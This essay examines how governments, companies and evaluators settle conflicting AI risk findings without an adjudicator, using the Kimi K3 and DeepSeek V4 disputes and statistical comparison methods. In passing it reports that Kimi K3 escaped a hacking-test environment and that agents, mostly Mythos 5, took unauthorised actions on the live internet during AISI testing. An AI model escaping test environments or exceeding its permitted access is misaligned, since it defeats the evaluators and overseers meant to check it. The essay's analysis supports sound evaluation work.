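# Resolving Disagreements over AI Risk Findings Without an Adjudicating Body

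## Why AI risk findings conflict and why nobody can rule on them

Governments, companies and research groups test advanced AI systems and publish conclusions about what the systems can do and how dangerous they are. Some of these conclusions contradict each other, and no court, panel or agency has the authority to say which is right. That leaves the parties with weaker methods, such as comparing their statistics, rerunning a test together, letting outsiders inspect the evidence, writing down where they differ, or negotiating.

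A small dispute from August 2026 has most of the usual features of these conflicts. Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity firm, ran Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through a hacking test built by the British government's AI Security Institute. The firm found that the model had escaped the test environment and concluded that it lacked sufficient cyber controls, as The Straits Times reported in *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The institute blamed the test's set-up, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment. Both sides seem to accept that the model escaped, but they disagree about whether this counts against the model or the test. Neither was a disinterested judge, since the institute had supplied the environment and the firm had made the accusation,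 and no third party had the power to decide.

### Terms

Frontier Security's conclusion is a *finding*, meaning a published conclusion about an AI system's capability, behaviour or risk, with the evidence offered for it. The hacking test was an *evaluation*, a structured test whose result is one kind of evidence for a finding. Much of the work in an evaluation is *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Careless elicitation makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is. But AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of what government testers agreed in late 2025, allows evaluators to test a model's best-case performance or its performance in expected everyday use, depending on the purpose.

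A *safety institute* is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI, whatever its official name. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In *consultation*, the two parties to a conflict talk to each other, and no third party has the power to decide. In *mediation*, a third party helps and may suggest a settlement but cannot impose one. In *adjudication*, a third party makes a decision that the disputants must accept. *Arbitration* is adjudication in which the disputants have agreed on who will decide. *Consensus*, in diplomatic use, means only that no participant formally objects, so a government can join a consensus without believing what it states.

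### Four kinds of disagreement

Some conflicts are about the measurement. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. Disputes like this have a technical remedy. The parties compare their methods and margins of error and, if that fails, run the test again. One side can then show the other its mistake.

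Evaluators can also agree on a result and draw opposite conclusions about harm. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that the model scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading US models. The US models gained full control of the target system on 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 on none. Shen took this as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. Two weeks later, Frontier Security's finding supported that anxiety. Both findings can be true, since a model can be mediocre at hacking and still have poor restraints. How dangerous Kimi K3 is depends on things neither test measured, such as who will use it and against which targets.

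Specialists describe this gap by distinguishing *hazard*, the ability to cause harm, from *risk*, which also takes account of how likely and how severe the harm is in actual use. AISI provided a clear example in August 2026, described by 吕 (2026) in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In 10 of 122 runs of a security evaluation, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and 17 of the 19 recorded incidents involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI stressed that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the conditions differed from those of public use. The result is therefore good evidence of hazard but weak evidence of risk to the public. AISI added, however, that harm could also come from agents working inside laboratories or in other privileged settings, which may resemble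 the test more closely than a public chatbot does.

To settle an argument of this sort, the parties have to spell out the chain of steps from a test result to an injury, which evaluators call a risk model, and find the step they disagree on. Repeating the same evaluation would not settle the argument. The government testers whose discussions AISI summarised were still undecided about whether evaluations should use risk models at all.

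People who agree about the size of a risk may still disagree about whether to bear it. Estimating a risk is called *risk assessment*, and deciding what to do about it is called *risk management*. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that discussion of an event's likelihood and consequences should rest on evidence, while each jurisdiction may rightly want to set its own threshold. Governments do set different thresholds. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, the most advanced models (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The US Commerce Department has charged CAISI with helping industry develop voluntary standards. Better data might narrow that difference a little, but most of it concerns how much cost and delay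 a government will accept in return for how much safety. Governments can only bargain over that or live with different rules.

Disputes over honesty are the hardest to resolve, because a party that suspects fabrication will discount whatever data the other side brings. The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, quickly became one of this kind. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, US officials accused the company of distilling American models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. China's Commerce Ministry flatly rejected the charge while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, as CSET noted in its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September a US intelligence advisory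 extended the accusation to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and judged that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted by the Associated Press (2026). China's foreign ministry called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

Unfavorable findings about a rival's models also invite suspicion. When CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, its parent agency, NIST, published the evaluation with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". The figures may be sound, but a reader in Beijing has little reason to accept them without checking when the Commerce Department presents them this way. In such cases, it helps to have access to the model, to the raw logs, or to someone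 who has seen them and whom both sides trust.

### Who produces the findings

CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, and is the main public source of American government findings. Since June 2026 the US government has also run a classified benchmarking process, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Britain's AISI has the widest reputation. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let it test models before deployment. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body to get access to assess its safety. Within a week, AISI published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure. But AISI cannot impose decisions on governments or companies, as CEPA pointed out.

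The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It has authority over companies that sell in Europe but not over another government's findings. In China, CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) is a research body under the industry ministry, and CnAISDA (the China AI Safety and Development Association) is a group of Chinese institutions that acts as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes.

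Private evaluators do testing that governments do not. METR, in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can replicate themselves, and Apollo Research, in London, looks for deceptive and scheming behaviour. China also has private evaluators, so criticism of Chinese models does not come only from their rivals. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Reuters, 2026) covers the work of one of them, Fangcun AI. Another, Concordia AI, tested a later version of DeepSeek V4 Pro in November 2026 at DeepSeek's request.

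Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia handled the whole evaluation, from designing the tests to interpreting the scores. DeepSeek had no part in checking or changing the conclusions and could not block them. The two sides agreed on the fee beforehand, so it did not depend on the outcome. Such terms stop a client from editing the results, but the client can still choose who does the testing. American developers are also expanding their work with outside evaluators, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

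The developers publish findings of their own. They know their systems best and have the most to lose from a bad result.

### The Network

The nearest thing to a common institution is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Its ten members are the European Union, the United States, Canada, the UK, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). China is not a member, although CEPA lists it with Germany, Brazil and Israel among the countries that have set up institutes since the Network began.

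When the Network took its new name, it also took on a mandate that centres on the science of measurement. Its published accounts of its work describe no procedure for hearing a dispute and no power to overrule a member. It issues guidance and occasionally runs joint tests. The points of consensus it published in February 2026 are sensible and fairly general: evaluators should fix their objectives beforehand, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give estimates of uncertainty. A fuller document on best practice followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its advice on making evaluations comparable, from the settings a model runs under to the criteria for scoring its answers. Such guidance should prevent some disputes over measurement, but it is much less help when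 two governments disagree about acceptable risk or think each other dishonest.

The members don't claim to be neutral either. NIST said in its February announcement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), that as the Network's discussions went on, CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science. It also listed countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of CAISI's participation. This is not improper, since government delegations exist to represent their governments. But it would be hard for the Network to pass as an impartial judge between an American finding and a Chinese one, even if China joined.

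### Why no referee exists

International courts can hear a case only if the parties consent. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, takes contentious cases only between states, and both must have consented for the single case, through a treaty, or by a standing declaration. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China does not have one. Moonshot and Frontier Security are companies, so they could not appear there at all.

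A treaty could supply consent in advance, but no AI treaty creates a tribunal for rival findings. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves disputes about its interpretation to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose, and it does not oblige them to apply it to national security activities. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that technology executives' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent, which suggests that much of that law is still missing. Existing bodies have other jobs. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence, while the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the subject of Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), brings governments, companies and academics together to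 talk. Any talks between Washington and Beijing about AI are also consultation.

Secrecy would hamper a tribunal even if states consented to one. Thurnherr sorted the information that the British and American institutes hold by how safely they could share it with the rest of the Network. Evaluation standards were easy to share. Detailed evaluation methods fell into a grey area, because the techniques that bring out a dangerous capability also help anyone who wants to misuse it. Thurnherr recommended withholding results from before a model's release by default, because a leak could help economic competitors and geopolitical rivals, and a developer that felt exposed might stop cooperating with the institute wherever the law did not compel it to. These limits were meant for governments on good terms. A tribunal between the United States and China would need to see at least as much information,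 and those states trust each other far less.

### Whether to create one

Pressure for some kind of authority grew in September 2026. The call from 21 countries and the Commission raised the possibility of an international oversight body. More than 100 experts pressed for independent oversight of the top AI companies, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026). Even the heads of AI companies appealed to the United Nations at a meeting, according to Associated Press coverage excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). Overseeing companies differs from judging between two governments' findings, but several of the arguments apply to both.

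The best argument for a standing adjudicating body is that every present source of findings has a stake in the answer. Developers sell the systems. Private evaluators often need the developers' cooperation, and sometimes their fees. CAISI has said that it advocates for US interests. CEPA observed that governments don't want to rely on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments, and a body with its own staff and equipment would give them an alternative. It could also spare developers the overlapping evaluation regimes that CEPA feared, and weaken their incentive to move to wherever standards are lowest, which worried Thurnherr. Governments may also need a ruling before experts agree. If a government must decide this month whether to restrict a model, a decent ruling now may be more useful than a better one after the model has spread.

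However, the science is young, and a referee would often have to rule on questions that its own experts had not settled. In its discussions, the Network did not agree on how flexible a report template should be or settle on a way to test a whole AI system (the model together with its tools and surrounding software). Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that he doubted whether any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Thurnherr warned that research could become a "monoculture" if institutes stopped duplicating each other's work, and that a strategy is difficult to correct once many institutes have adopted it. The Kimi K3 affair gives some support to that worry. A weakness in the set-up of a test became public because a private American firm was using a British government environment on a Chinese model. A sole authorised tester might have found the same weakness,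 but it would have had less reason to announce it.

A referee's legitimacy would also depend on which of the four kinds of disagreement it was ruling on. Expertise could justify a ruling on whether a score is right, but not on how much danger a country should tolerate, and governments would have good grounds to ignore a ruling of the second kind. The case for a referee is therefore strongest in disputes over measurement, which are also the disputes the parties are most likely to resolve by themselves. Even a referee limited to measurement would need access to models and test material that governments and developers now keep to themselves, and the US and Chinese governments would have to promise in advance to accept results that go against them.

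## Checking whether two test results really conflict

Two parties trying to settle a measurement dispute by themselves should first check whether their results really conflict. Scores can differ even when neither tester is wrong, because the testers ran different versions of a model, set it different tasks, gave it different tools, or used too few tasks to distinguish a real difference from chance. The parties can rule out these explanations one at a time and treat any difference that remains as a real disagreement.

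The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 is a good worked example because both sides published a fair amount of detail. CAISI put the headline gap at eight months and read DeepSeek's figures as implying two. A narrower conflict, over SWE-bench Verified, is easier to examine. Both sides ran this public test, in which a model has to repair real faults in open-source software. CAISI found that V4 solved 74 per cent of the tasks, while DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 80.6 per cent.

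### The same model, tasks and protocol

Two tests can cover different versions of a model under the same name. In November 2026 Concordia AI assessed "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813", a different version from the one CAISI measured in April, so its results cannot confirm or refute CAISI's. Laboratories can easily make sure they are testing the same April model, because DeepSeek released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any laboratory can download the same files. A company that offers its model only through an online service can change it without telling anyone.

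Identical weight files can still perform differently if the server software has a bug or the operator stores the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check for errors, it reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got 90 per cent, compared with 90.1 in DeepSeek's report.

This check shows that CAISI did not accidentally leave V4's reasoning switched off, at least on this test. V4 can reason at length before it answers or skip the reasoning, and without reasoning its GPQA-Diamond score in DeepSeek's table drops to 72.9 per cent. CAISI could still have used the middle setting without noticing, since that scores 89.1 per cent. More importantly, SWE-bench Verified gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps, while GPQA-Diamond only has it answer questions, so this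 check would not have revealed a fault in the tools or the multi-step setup.

The tasks need checking too, because different versions of a test can share a name. DeepSeek reported 67.9 per cent on a test called Terminal-Bench 2.0 and about 72 on its "Verified" subset. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes a version with 489. If CAISI also used the shorter version in April, the 11 missing tasks explain very little of the gap. DeepSeek's 80.6 per cent comes to 403 tasks out of 500. V4's score on the remaining 489 would be 80.2 per cent if it solved all 11 missing tasks and 82.4 if it solved none, and both figures are well above 74.

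That leaves the rest of the *test protocol*, which is all the choices behind an evaluation, including tasks, prompts, tools, token budget and scoring. (A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The two sides' protocols were quite different. DeepSeek used its own testing framework, with separate tools for running commands and editing files, and let the model take up to 500 steps and view up to 512,000 tokens at once. CAISI used a general-purpose agent from Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, and gave each attempt a budget of 500,000 "weighted tokens". It counted text the model wrote at full weight, new text the model read at 23 per cent, and all text the model read, including repeats, at 2 per cent.

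The last item can use up much of the budget, because an agent typically rereads the whole conversation at every step. An agent that took 250 steps and read an average of 100,000 tokens at each would read 25 million tokens. Counted at 2 per cent, those tokens would use up CAISI's entire budget, even without the tokens the agent wrote. DeepSeek's limits would have let the same agent continue for another 250 steps. CAISI's evaluation does not report how many attempts ran out of budget, so the size of this effect is unknown.

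CAISI warned in a footnote that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', "likely due to system prompt, scaffolding, and token budget differences". The system prompt is the standing instruction a model gets before its task, and scaffolding is the software that gives it tools and feeds back the results. Other test results make this explanation plausible. In DeepSeek's own tests, changing only the amount of reasoning moved V4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 73.6 to 80.6 per cent, a difference about as large as the one in dispute. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt supplied by its developer.

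Differences in scoring are easy to overlook. For example, CAISI averages results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, differently from the organisation that owns the test, so its figures do not match the official ones even when every answer is the same.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that somebody might have set, and a model that does well on one sample may do a little worse on another. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this accident, is

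SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

On 500 tasks, CAISI's 74 per cent has a standard error of 1.96 percentage points and DeepSeek's 80.6 per cent has one of 1.77. To test the difference, a statistician divides it by the combined standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The difference of 6.6 points is 2.5 times its standard error of 2.64 points. If the two protocols were equally good at drawing out the model's ability, chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 80 comparisons.

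Metrologists, the scientists of measurement, have a closely related number for comparing laboratories:

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U is the *expanded uncertainty*, normally twice the standard error. The range from x − U to x + U should then contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. An E_n with a magnitude above 1 indicates a discrepancy. For SWE-bench Verified, the expanded uncertainties are 3.9 and 3.5 points, and E_n is 1.25.

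Readers often compare error bars by eye instead, which would mislead them here. CAISI's range runs from 70.1 to 77.9 and DeepSeek's from 77.1 to 84.1. The difference between the results is too large to comfortably attribute to chance, even though the ranges overlap slightly. The formula adds the squares of the margins rather than the margins themselves because two results are rarely both off by their full margins in opposite directions.

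The verdict isn't very secure, however. In its July report, CAISI gave V4's score as 73.6 per cent with a standard error of 2.8 points, but the formula gives 2.0 points for 489 tasks. An error of 2.8 points corresponds to about 250 tasks, so CAISI may have scored V4 on only part of the test. With the larger error, E_n falls to 1.06, barely above the threshold of 1.

There is also a problem with the formula itself, which treats the two results as independent, as though each laboratory had drawn its own tasks. They used essentially the same ones. A very easy task is easy for both, and a nearly impossible one is impossible for both, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The right comparison goes task by task. Let b be the number of tasks that V4 solved for DeepSeek and failed for CAISI, and c the number for which the reverse happened.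 The tasks with matching results drop out, and the paired test (statisticians call it McNemar's test) is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A gap of 6.6 points on 500 tasks means that b exceeds c by 33. If the two laboratories' outcomes were unrelated, they would differ on about 177 tasks and z would be 2.5, as before. If they differed on 93 tasks, 63 one way and 30 the other, z would be 3.4. If they differed on only 33 tasks, all in DeepSeek's favor, z would be 5.7. Pairing is therefore likely to strengthen the case that the two set-ups produce different results. But nobody can calculate b and c from the two totals, so each side would have to release its results for every task.

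A paired test still doesn't account for all random variation. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and measuring how often that happens requires repeated attempts. NIST has tested a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which can estimate several sources of variation together. On data from 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, it often estimated the uncertainty more precisely than the usual techniques.

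### How national laboratories compare results

Metrologists needed E_n because they had the same problem AI evaluators have now. Every industrial country has a national measurement institute that maintains its standards for quantities such as mass, voltage and temperature. A manufacturer in Brazil needs to know that a kilogram certified in Japan matches one certified in Brazil, but neither country's institute outranks the other.

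Their solution is the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, which the directors of 38 countries' institutes signed in 1999. (CIPM is the French abbreviation for the International Committee for Weights and Measures.) The institutes test one another through key comparisons. They agree on a written protocol, then send an object such as a metal weight or an electrical resistor from one laboratory to the next. Each laboratory measures it and submits its result, with an uncertainty, before seeing the other laboratories' results. The group then calculates a reference value from the results themselves, often as an average that gives more weight to the more precise laboratories. A public database records how far each institute was from the reference value and how uncertain that deviation is.

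Under one rule, if a laboratory's result looks odd, the laboratory coordinating the comparison asks it to check its arithmetic, but does not say how large the anomaly is or whether the result is too high or too low. The laboratory can then correct a real mistake, but it does not know what change would bring its result into line with the others.

When results differ by more than their stated uncertainties, chance may be the cause, since a 95 per cent range should miss the true value about one time in 20. Otherwise, somebody has made a mistake, the laboratories have measured slightly different things, or at least one of them has overstated its precision. E_n cannot distinguish between these explanations. Without declaring anyone right, the arrangement requires the institute with the outlying result to find the cause or claim a larger uncertainty in future. If it does neither, other countries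 have less reason to accept its certificates.

Sometimes nobody finds out why results conflict. For decades, measurements of the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity, have disagreed by more than their stated errors. In 2018 the international committee that recommends values for physical constants multiplied the uncertainties of the individual measurements by 3.9 to make them consistent. Metrologists sometimes call this unexplained extra disagreement "dark uncertainty".

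AI evaluations probably contain a lot of uncertainty that their stated margins leave out. In metrology, the expanded uncertainty U is supposed to cover every known source of error, including the instrument and the method, but the margins on AI scores usually cover only sampling. In the V4 case, adding about 4 points to the expanded uncertainty for differences in set-up would bring E_n down from 1.25 to 1. That allowance is modest, since the reasoning setting alone moves the score by 7 points. But an evaluator who accepts it can no longer use the same scores to distinguish models that are 4 or 5 points apart.

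If CAISI's protocol lowers scores on SWE-bench Verified, it should lower every model's. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 lost about 2 points, from 80.8 per cent in DeepSeek's table to 79 in CAISI's test, while V4 lost 7. That difference is awkward for CAISI's explanation, but perhaps V4 depends more on its scaffold. DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents on the same computing platform, so the model may well perform best in similar conditions. However, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points if the scores are independent, so it may only be noise.

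An open-weight model would suit a key comparison very well because every laboratory can have an identical copy and testing doesn't wear it out. CAISI and DeepSeek had such a model in V4, but they had no agreed protocol, and CAISI already had DeepSeek's results to compare with its own.

### Eight months or two

The larger conflict, over how far V4 is behind, is mostly about which tasks to count, so all of the reported results can be correct. CAISI reported nine benchmarks, only two of which, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond, appear in DeepSeek's main table. V4 was roughly level with leading US models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, but did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, it scored 46 per cent against 79 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

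To combine so many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI borrowed a technique from educational testing, where examiners want to rank students and exam questions on a single scale. This is the one-parameter item response model:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Each AI model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance p that a model solves a task is one half when the model's ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole grid of successes and failures.

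The model gives the odds that an AI system solves a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) as e^(θ − δ). For two systems on the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI set the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, much like the Elo ratings of chess players. A lead of D points therefore means an odds ratio of 10^(D/400).

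CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 ± 28, Opus 4.6 at 999 ± 27, V4 at 800 ± 28, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46. These margins are 95 per cent ranges, so they can go straight into the formula for E_n.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Odds ratio | 95 per cent range | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro | 460 ± 40 | 14 | 11 to 18 | 11.6 |
| Opus 4.6 over V4 Pro | 199 ± 39 | 3.1 | 2.5 to 3.9 | 5.1 |
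| V4 Pro over GPT-5.4 mini | 51 ± 54 | 1.3 | 0.98 to 1.8 | 0.95 |

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini could be zero. The margins of error on the leads are probably somewhat too wide, because they assume independent errors, but all the models faced largely the same tasks.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that ability is a single quantity. V4 is close to the best US models in mathematics and far behind them in abstract reasoning, and a single rating averages the two. The average also depends on the weights. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine reported benchmarks, counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. Equal weighting is defensible, but an evaluator who gave mathematics more weight would have found a smaller gap. The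 margin of 28 points almost certainly does not cover such choices.

Converting points into months adds more uncertainty. CAISI judged that V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. This method works well when the best models are improving quickly, but when progress is flat, a tiny difference in ability can translate into a long lag. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own index of model capabilities, rated GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5.1, released three months later, at 150.2 (range 148.4 to 151.9). A model that scored 150 could be matched to either, and its estimated lag would change by three months depending on which was chosen.

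The two-month figure also needs correcting. CAISI inferred it from DeepSeek's scores, which put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek was more modest in its own report, writing that V4's reasoning performance fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". In internal agent tests, it found that V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before V4.

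The actual disagreement is between a lag of eight months on CAISI's tasks and three to six months on DeepSeek's. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The data in that comparison end in December 2025, so they can't independently check V4's lag, but they suggest that neither figure is extraordinary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treated DeepSeek's own estimate as broadly consistent with a seven-month American lead. *DeepSeek V4*, a review in the newsletter ChinaTalk, quoted the three to six months and added that the gap "feels further".

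### Objections to CAISI's figures

PortBench, which CAISI built, is the software engineering benchmark that counts most clearly against V4. It tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 scored 43.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. With CAISI's standard errors of 5.4 and 2.6 points, E_n is about 2.9, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. But CAISI keeps the benchmark private, so DeepSeek cannot rerun it or look for tasks that are faulty or unfair to its model.

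CAISI has a good reason to keep some tests private. Developers train their models on text from the internet, which may include the answers to public tests, and a model that has seen the answers scores higher than its skills warrant. This contamination could explain why V4 does well on public tests and less well on private ones, but V4 could also be worse at the skills the private tests measure. To separate the two explanations, somebody could write new tasks in the style of a public benchmark and see whether V4's score falls more than other models' scores do.

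The case against V4 also rests on benchmarks other than PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private organisation, owns the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so DeepSeek could seek a check there without going through the US government. CAISI's main hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, draws on challenges from a platform at Arizona State University, and CAISI now describes it as public. V4 scored 32 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent. However, CAISI ran V4 on only some of these tasks and used the item response model to estimate its performance on the rest, so the result is weaker than it looks.

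CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, which matters because anyone who picks benchmarks after seeing the scores can make almost any model look good or bad. DeepSeek made no such commitment about its own selection. But advance commitment does not make a selection neutral, since an evaluator may already know which kinds of task suit which country's models. Outsiders also have to take the evaluator's word that it chose the list in advance, unless it published the list before testing began.

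The other objection is that CAISI may have had a political motive. The Decoder's news article on the evaluation, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". There are grounds for this suspicion. NIST's press release of September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models, and that CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems". In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* raised further concerns about the centre's independence, reporting that its staff answered to the White House and that it had no permanent leader. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, which would make future disputes harder to check than this one.

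The Decoder also contrasted CAISI's chart, which showed a widening gap, with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a private index on which the gap had stayed fairly steady. That is a fair criticism of the chart, but CAISI's written conclusion was only that the US lead tends to be about eight months.

A biased evaluator would have had to skew the results through choices such as the benchmarks, the weights and the token budget, and CAISI disclosed many of these. It also published results that favor DeepSeek. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In July it judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with a US model from December 2025, implying a six-month gap. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a US model only four months older. The comparison with V4 is imperfect because CAISI's July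 results no longer included ARC-AGI-2. Still, an agency determined to exaggerate the American lead would be unlikely to have published those figures. National interest is a good reason to examine CAISI's choices closely, but so far reviewers have found debatable weights and a tight token budget, and no sign of false scores.

### What a common protocol can settle

Much of this trouble would disappear if everyone tested models in the same way, and governments have begun to publish guidance on how to do so. NIST went first, publishing a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes its three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science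 built on that draft in its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

The Network's document contains much that would have helped with V4. It advises evaluators to record the model version, the company or server that ran it, the version of the testing code and every relevant setting. It also advises them to keep complete logs of what the model read and wrote, run several attempts at each task, and report standard errors or confidence intervals. It recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before testing the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes disclosure principles for developers, governments and independent evaluators, partly so that others can compare their results.

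But two evaluators could follow the Network's advice fully and still get different scores. The Network wants everyone to grade answers in the same way, but it allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test. To compare models fairly, evaluators may hold the set-up constant, as CAISI did with its agent and budgets. To find out what one model can do at its best, they should adapt the set-up to that model, which is roughly what DeepSeek did. The gap between 74 and 80.6 per cent may exist partly because the two tests had different, legitimate purposes.

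Good elicitation practice can make scores harder to compare. The Network suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators tune their prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, so that they don't tune on the tasks they report. On SWE-bench Verified, that would leave 100 to 150 tasks for the final score. The standard error of a 74 per cent score would then be around 4 points, and the difference between CAISI's and DeepSeek's results would no longer count as a discrepancy. The Network acknowledges that the right split depends on how many tasks are available, so the remedy is to use larger benchmarks.

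The document's scope is also narrow. It covers automated tests, which a computer grades, and mostly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of a model's tendency to misbehave, and of *uplift*, meaning how much a model helps a person do something they otherwise could not. (NIST opened a draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment in November.) It also excludes tests of agents, although the Network notes that many of its practices apply to them. The sharpest numerical conflict over V4 is on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents, so it falls largely outside the guidance.

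The document does not cover how to interpret results either. It would not help the parties decide whether abstract puzzles should count as much as mathematics, or whether a gap in scores amounts to three months or eight. It also would not help a government work out from V4's capabilities what harm V4 might do.

The Network's one piece of advice that bears directly on disputes is that evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate substantial discrepancies. It does not define "substantial", but evaluators and developers could use E_n to do so. They could agree beforehand that whenever the magnitude of E_n exceeds 1 on a shared benchmark, both will share their results and logs for every task. With such an agreement, CAISI and DeepSeek could have run the paired test, found the 33 or more tasks on which their outcomes differed, and checked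 whether V4 had run out of budget, misused an unfamiliar tool or written a bad repair. If the logs did not explain the difference, the two sides could rerun those tasks under a single protocol, much as AISI and CAISI worked together on Kimi K3.

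## Repeating the test together

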